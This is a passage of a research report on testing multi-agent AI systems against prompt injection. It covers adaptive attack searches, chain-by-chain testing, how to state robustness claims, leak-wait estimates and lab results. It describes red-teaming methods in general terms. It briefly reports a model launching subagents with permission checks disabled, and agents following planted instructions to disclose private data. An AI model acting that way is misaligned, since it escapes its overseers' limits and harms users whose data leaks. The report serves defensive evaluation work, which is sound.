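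The target must also be able to do what the attacker wants. Otherwise, it may appear robust only because it cannot do the task. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by giving their target each of the attacker's goals directly, as a user's request, and running each case 50 times. They used the share of cases in which it succeeded at least once as a rough ceiling on any attack's success rate. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, one of the attacks that failed in all five trials asked for a password file in a folder used by Macs. Macs do not normally have that file, so there may have been nothing to steal.

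A tester can attack the last agent in the chain first, then add the earlier agents one at a time. The first search runs on the last agent alone, which receives the attacker's instruction in the form its parent would use. Once some texts work, the tester adds the preceding agent and starts the next search from those texts. If that search fails, a lack of feedback is a less likely explanation, because the starting texts already worked on part of the chain.

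This check also shows where the protection comes from. If the last agent resists on its own, the hops may be adding little. If attacks succeed far less often once a particular agent joins the chain, that agent or its filter is probably responsible. Climbing the Hill trained its attacker in a similar way, against increasingly robust targets, and the attacker eventually broke 87.4% of AgentDojo cases within 100 tries. But lengthening the chain in steps does not rule out a weak search. The injections that work on a short chain may all be of a kind that fails on a longer one, where a different kind would have worked.

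The most direct way to rule out a lack of feedback as the reason an attack failed is to let the evaluator's attacker see the intermediate messages. The search can then score each text by how many agents it gets past. In the three-agent example, about 15 of 150 tries get past the first agent, so the search can start by improving the success rate there. If it raises that rate from 10% to 90%, the end-to-end rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and another 150 tries have a 74% chance of at least one success.

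Real attackers usually cannot see these messages, but a text found this way can still work for an attacker who has never seen them. A search that fails even with access to the messages is therefore stronger evidence of robustness. The score must track whether the attack succeeds, as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers, so similarity to the attacker's wording is a poor basis for scoring.

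Testers can also learn more from failed attacks by comparing them with one another, as Chen and colleagues did in *Learning to Inject*. Their attack succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where template attacks had failed completely.

Plotting attack success against budget and attacker strength tests whether the search was too weak. If success is still rising at the largest budget, or rises with a better attacking model, the test has not reached the system's limit. Hofer and colleagues raised the success rate of their general-purpose texts against Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2% by replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker.

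When an attack's success rate levels off as it makes more tries, this shows only that one search has mostly stopped finding new successes. The search by Damianakis and Psounis that rewrote AgentDojo's template gained only about one percentage point between 529 and 601 tries, but Climbing the Hill broke far more cases on the same target with 100 tries. If several very different attackers leveled off at about the same success rate, that would be better evidence that few further attacks exist within the test's limits.

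If every attacker scores zero at every budget, the tester cannot tell from the plot which of the three explanations applies. The tester then has to shorten the chain, weaken the defense or use a weaker model until some attacks succeed, and then gradually restore the full system.

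## What a credible robustness claim for a hierarchy must state

Calling a system "robust to prompt injection" means that attackers with particular resources rarely achieve particular goals against it. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by one group of agents, but another group succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the claim also states the attackers' resources, their goals and the system tested.

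### The system and the attacker

A developer should identify the exact system: the model version that runs each agent, the links between agents, each agent's instructions and tools, and the permissions that software enforces. Changing any one of these can change the result. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, a hierarchy never leaked data by email when every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but it did when the subagents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

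The system that runs may also differ from the one in the diagram. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with those models in September 2026. According to the review, Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled in rare cases (under 0.01%). If agents can create other agents, the developer should explain what stops them from giving the new ones weaker limits.

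The claim must describe the attacker's position just as precisely: where the attacker can write, what they know, what they see after each try and how many tries they get. Knowledge of the hierarchy's structure matters a great deal. Most of the attacks Liang and colleagues designed failed once the attacker no longer knew how the agents were connected. The developer should also list the entry points that the test left out. For example, a test that plants text in applicants' records shows little about what happens when a recruiter pastes a stranger's document into a request.

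Results for one attacker goal don't carry over to another, since a model that refuses to email private data may still copy it into a public table. Some goals should require only actions the agents are authorized to take, such as issuing a refund for the wrong amount, because defenses that block extra actions can miss these attacks.

### The search and its results

At least one search for attacks has to cover the defended hierarchy from end to end. The attacker inserts text at the real entry point, revises it after failures, and succeeds only if the last agent does what the attacker wants. Separate tests of each agent cannot replace this search, because how likely an injection is to succeed against one agent often depends on how it got past the previous one.

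The attacker should also differ from any used to train the defense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This gives some evidence that the model learned more than how to resist one attacker.

An attacker that keeps reusing one successful trick can miss other weaknesses, so the developer should report how many kinds of attack the search tried and how many worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study called ASPIRE that compared two searches. The search that refined what had already worked had an attack success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that looked for new approaches had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81.

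The developer should report the share of scenarios that the search broke at several search budgets, and how often the best text it found works when users make ordinary requests. The more often it works, the sooner a planted text is likely to cause harm. Success rates at each hop show which agents stop attacks. If the orchestrator stops most of them, for example, the developer should test again before giving it a cheaper model.

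Utility under attack can reveal damage that the ASR misses. In Naik and colleagues' tests with the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 leaked data in only 3% to 6% of runs, but the share of users' questions it answered correctly fell from 98% without an attack to about 64% with an attack text in the database. The check looked for exact keywords and may have counted some good answers as wrong, but the attack still disrupted far more requests than it exploited to leak data.

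Each figure also needs an uncertainty range and the number of scenarios and distinct user tasks behind it. If the search never succeeded, the developer should report whether the same search works with the defense turned off.

### Guarantees and expiry dates

Some protections hold whatever a model does, such as the software limits on each agent's tools in Paul and Nandy's system. Whether an agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use depends on the model, so only tests can show how often it happens. A single attack success rate combines the two, so a reader may mistake a test result for a guarantee. The developer should list guarantees and test results separately and state the assumptions behind each guarantee, such as that the labels for which text to trust are correct.

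A measured result applies only to the system as tested. A new model version, instruction, tool, permission, link or place where outsiders can write should void the claim until the developer retests. So should a much stronger attacking model, even if the hierarchy has not changed. Google wrote in April 2026 that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. A guarantee can survive a model update, but a new connection can break it. For instance, Multi-CaMeL's guarantee does not cover agents that share memory.

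### A weak claim rewritten

Suppose the developer of the three-agent recruiting assistant advertises "a 0% attack success rate on a standard prompt injection benchmark". The benchmark was probably written for a single agent, and the claim does not even say whether the assistant could still do its job. A credible version might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We tested version 4 of the assistant, with the models, instructions, tools and permissions listed in the appendix. The attacker could write in one text field of an applicant's record and tried to get applicant data sent to an outside email address. The attacker knew the assistant's design and defenses, and learned after each try only whether the email had arrived. With up to 150 tries in each of 100 scenarios, each with a different user request, the attacker succeeded in 4 (95% interval: 1% to 10%). At least one text got past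 the database agent in 31 scenarios and past the orchestrator in 9. With our defenses off, the same search succeeded in 62. The benchmark's fixed texts never succeeded. We replayed the most successful text in 1,000 ordinary requests that read the record, and it leaked data in 2. The assistant completed 91% of tasks without an attack and 86% under attack. With our defenses off and no attack, it completed 94%. Software prevents the database agent from reading records that the user may not see. All our other results are measurements. We did not test pasted documents or attacks on Slack messages. The results no longer apply if we change any part of the system listed in the appendix, or after six months.

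This version is less flattering but more useful to a customer. For example, if recruiters never need to email outsiders, the customer can have software block outside addresses, which guarantees a protection that the developer had only measured. The attacker might then try to leak the data through Slack, which the developer did not test.

### How often a leak would happen

A customer also needs to know how long the system is likely to go without a leak. Suppose a planted text succeeds with probability p each time an agent reads it, and users' requests lead an agent to read it m times a day. The average wait for a leak is then

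1 / (p × m) days.

Naik and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 people and an attack that succeeds on 1 in 500 requests. If each person makes one request a day, the average wait for a leak is 1 / (0.002 × 100) = 5 days. The probability of at least one leak is about 63% within five days and 95% within 15. After planting the text, the attacker only has to wait, because each user request is another attempt.

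The estimate assumes that the system reads the planted text on every request and that every user has permission to see the private data. If only two of the 100 daily requests meet both conditions, the average wait rises to 250 days.

The success rate can also be very uncertain. Naik and colleagues ran each model 500 times for each combination of database size and type of attack text, so a rate of 1 in 500 means a single leak. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.005% to 1.1%, which gives an average wait between less than a day and more than six months.

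The estimated wait for a successful attack also depends on which runs are counted. In the email tests, o4-mini leaked once in 500 runs with one combination and never in the other 2,500. Pooling all the runs gives an average wait of 30 days at 100 requests a day. But the text that worked was run only 50 times with that combination, so an attacker who used only that text might succeed about once in 50 requests, or every half day. Picking a text because it succeeded once exaggerates its success rate, so the developer should test it in new runs before using that rate to estimate the wait.

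### Three published claims

The same conditions can help a reader interpret published results. The table covers Paul and Nandy's four combined defenses, T-Guard from Liang and colleagues, and multi-CaMeL from Peters-Gill and colleagues.

| | Four defenses: ASR falls to 4.2% | T-Guard: 94.8% of attacks blocked | Multi-CaMeL: ASR of 0.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Six agents, on models from 2024 | Magentic-One with GPT-4o | MultiAgentDojo hierarchies, on five models |
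| Attack texts | Revised against the agents' standing instructions, then fixed | Planned around the route, but not around T-Guard | Written for single agents |
| End-to-end search against the defended system | No | No | No |
| What counts as success | An agent acts outside its intended scope | The target agent carries out the attacker's instruction | The attacker's goal is achieved |
| Cost to users | A classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content | A check wrongly flags about 3.6% of harmless instructions | Agents complete 35.5% of tasks, compared with 67.6% without CaMeL |
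| Guaranteed by design | Agents cannot use tools outside their roles | Nothing, since trust scores are estimates | Tool output cannot add actions to the plan, if the software is correct |
| What the figure supports | The defenses stop most of a known set of attacks | T-Guard stops most attacks from a search that ignores it | The software worked as designed on known attacks |

None of the three figures measures how its defense would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Multi-CaMeL has the strongest claim to robustness because of its design, not its 0.0% figure.

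Statistical uncertainty is a smaller problem for Paul and Nandy. If their 4.2% comes from 700 independent attacks (50 for each of 14 vectors), the 95% interval is about 3% to 6%. An attacker who adapted to the four defenses could push the rate well outside that range.

### What the laboratories report

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all test injection with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defenses with non-adaptive attacks first, then adaptive ones. In a statement published the same month, Google DeepMind (2025) called for "continuous and adaptive evaluation". Its safety report for Gemini 4 includes results from replayed IPI Arena attacks, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Damianakis and Psounis add that Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new kinds of manipulation, not just new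 wordings.

Damianakis and Psounis also quote an Anthropic system card's warning that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that runs the IPI Arena. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card reports an adaptive ASR for coding of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

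The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that broke within 200 attempts, which would be an excellent result. If it is instead the share of individual attempts that succeeded, about 56% of scenarios would break within 200 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

Anthropic also tested injection for Mythos 5.1 in September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems among the contents of Anthropic's November card for the newest Claude models.

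OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models score too well on them. OpenAI's adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, failed in 99.79% of queries on indirect injection tests. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from the IPI Arena, with some of the model's safeguards on. The estimated probability of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

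The GPT-Red result is an average per query, so it can mislead readers about what a persistent attacker could do. A 99.79% failure rate for attacks means that about one in 476 queries succeeds. If every query had the same independent chance, an attacker with 150 queries would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. For adaptive jailbreaks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the budget, and this measure would also be more informative for injection. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach too, so a test with an unrelated attacker would be stronger evidence.

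None of these figures measures how often an injection succeeds when it has to pass through several agents. OpenAI is developing tests of unintended communication between agents. In one, an agent with a browsing task can find a simulated message board that contains instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

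Delegation differs from a message board because a subagent has to follow its parent's messages to do anything at all, whereas an agent can ignore a message board and still do its job. OpenAI notes that its measurements do not cover communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding product, although it had seen such communication in internal testing.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks for language model applications since the first edition in 2023. The ranking helps developers set priorities, but they still need a test procedure. The UK AI Security Institute provides Inspect, the evaluation framework that Naik and colleagues used. A shared framework makes a test easier to repeat, but the tester still has to choose the attacker.

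### Objections to requiring adaptive tests

Adaptive tests are expensive. With 150 tries in each of 100 scenarios, a search can require 15,000 runs of the whole hierarchy, and each run involves several agents. The search would cost $1,500 at an assumed 10 cents per run, or $75,000 at $5 per run for long tasks. Developers can save money by running a fixed set after minor updates and a full search only before major releases. The attacker itself may need little compute. Damianakis and Psounis estimate 0.6 seconds per try, so all 305,400 tries in their catalog search would take about 51 hours on one graphics processor.

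These savings still leave a problem for small companies. A search can stop when it succeeds, but against a robust system it usually runs to the end of its budget, so the most robust systems cost the most to test. A company that changes its hierarchy every week may never have a current result. It could restrict its claim to the few actions that would cause the most harm and use software to enforce limits on everything else.

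Another objection is that outsiders often cannot check the results. Kurakin and colleagues write that most developers of adaptive attackers withhold their code or models because of legitimate concerns about misuse. OpenAI, for example, measured GPT-Red's reported 84% success rate on an internal copy of the IPI Arena. A laboratory can still publish the scenarios, budget, scoring and results without the attack texts, and let an outside evaluator use the private attacker. It can also report results for a public attacker on the same scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis have released their code and the attacks it generated.

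However, public attackers may be too weak to confirm a private result. When Kurakin and colleagues ran their search with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. The search broke 13% when Argon itself was the attacker. An outsider with only open-weight models could have confirmed that Argon was vulnerable, but not the 13% rate. Outside evaluators with private access would help, though readers would have to trust them.

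Critics can also object that no real attacker has 200 tries and a full description of the system. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their setup favors the attacker and that their results don't estimate real-world risk. Developers can report attack success at every budget, so that readers can look up the one they consider realistic. Even so, a text that took hundreds of private tries to find may need only one try against a customer. Testers can also add a more realistic scenario. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-Red attack an AI-powered vending machine in its office to test attacks made with incomplete knowledge of the target.

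Nobody knows how large a budget of tries is realistic, and the first few tries of a long search can give a misleading estimate of the risk at a small budget. A search designed for 150 tries may spend the first ten exploring, while an attacker who has only ten would start with the most promising texts. To estimate the risk from that attacker, the tester has to run a separate search designed for ten tries. The tester should also measure how many failed tries the operator would notice, since detection could end a real attack early.

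The hardest objection to answer is that a tester can always make the attacker stronger, so testing has no natural stopping point. Argon looked perfect until a stronger model attacked it. The developer can set the standard in advance, for example by using the strongest model an attacker could plausibly obtain and repeating the test when a better one appears.

This standard requires a way to compare attackers. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at prompt injection is related to other hacking skills. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cybersecurity skills, while the next best attacking model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4%. But GLM-5.3 was no more successful against Argon than Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, so the benchmark is a rough guide at best. Some attackers may also have models that the developer cannot test with. If a single successful attack would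 be unacceptable, a low ASR is not enough, and the developer should make the action impossible in software or require a person to approve it.
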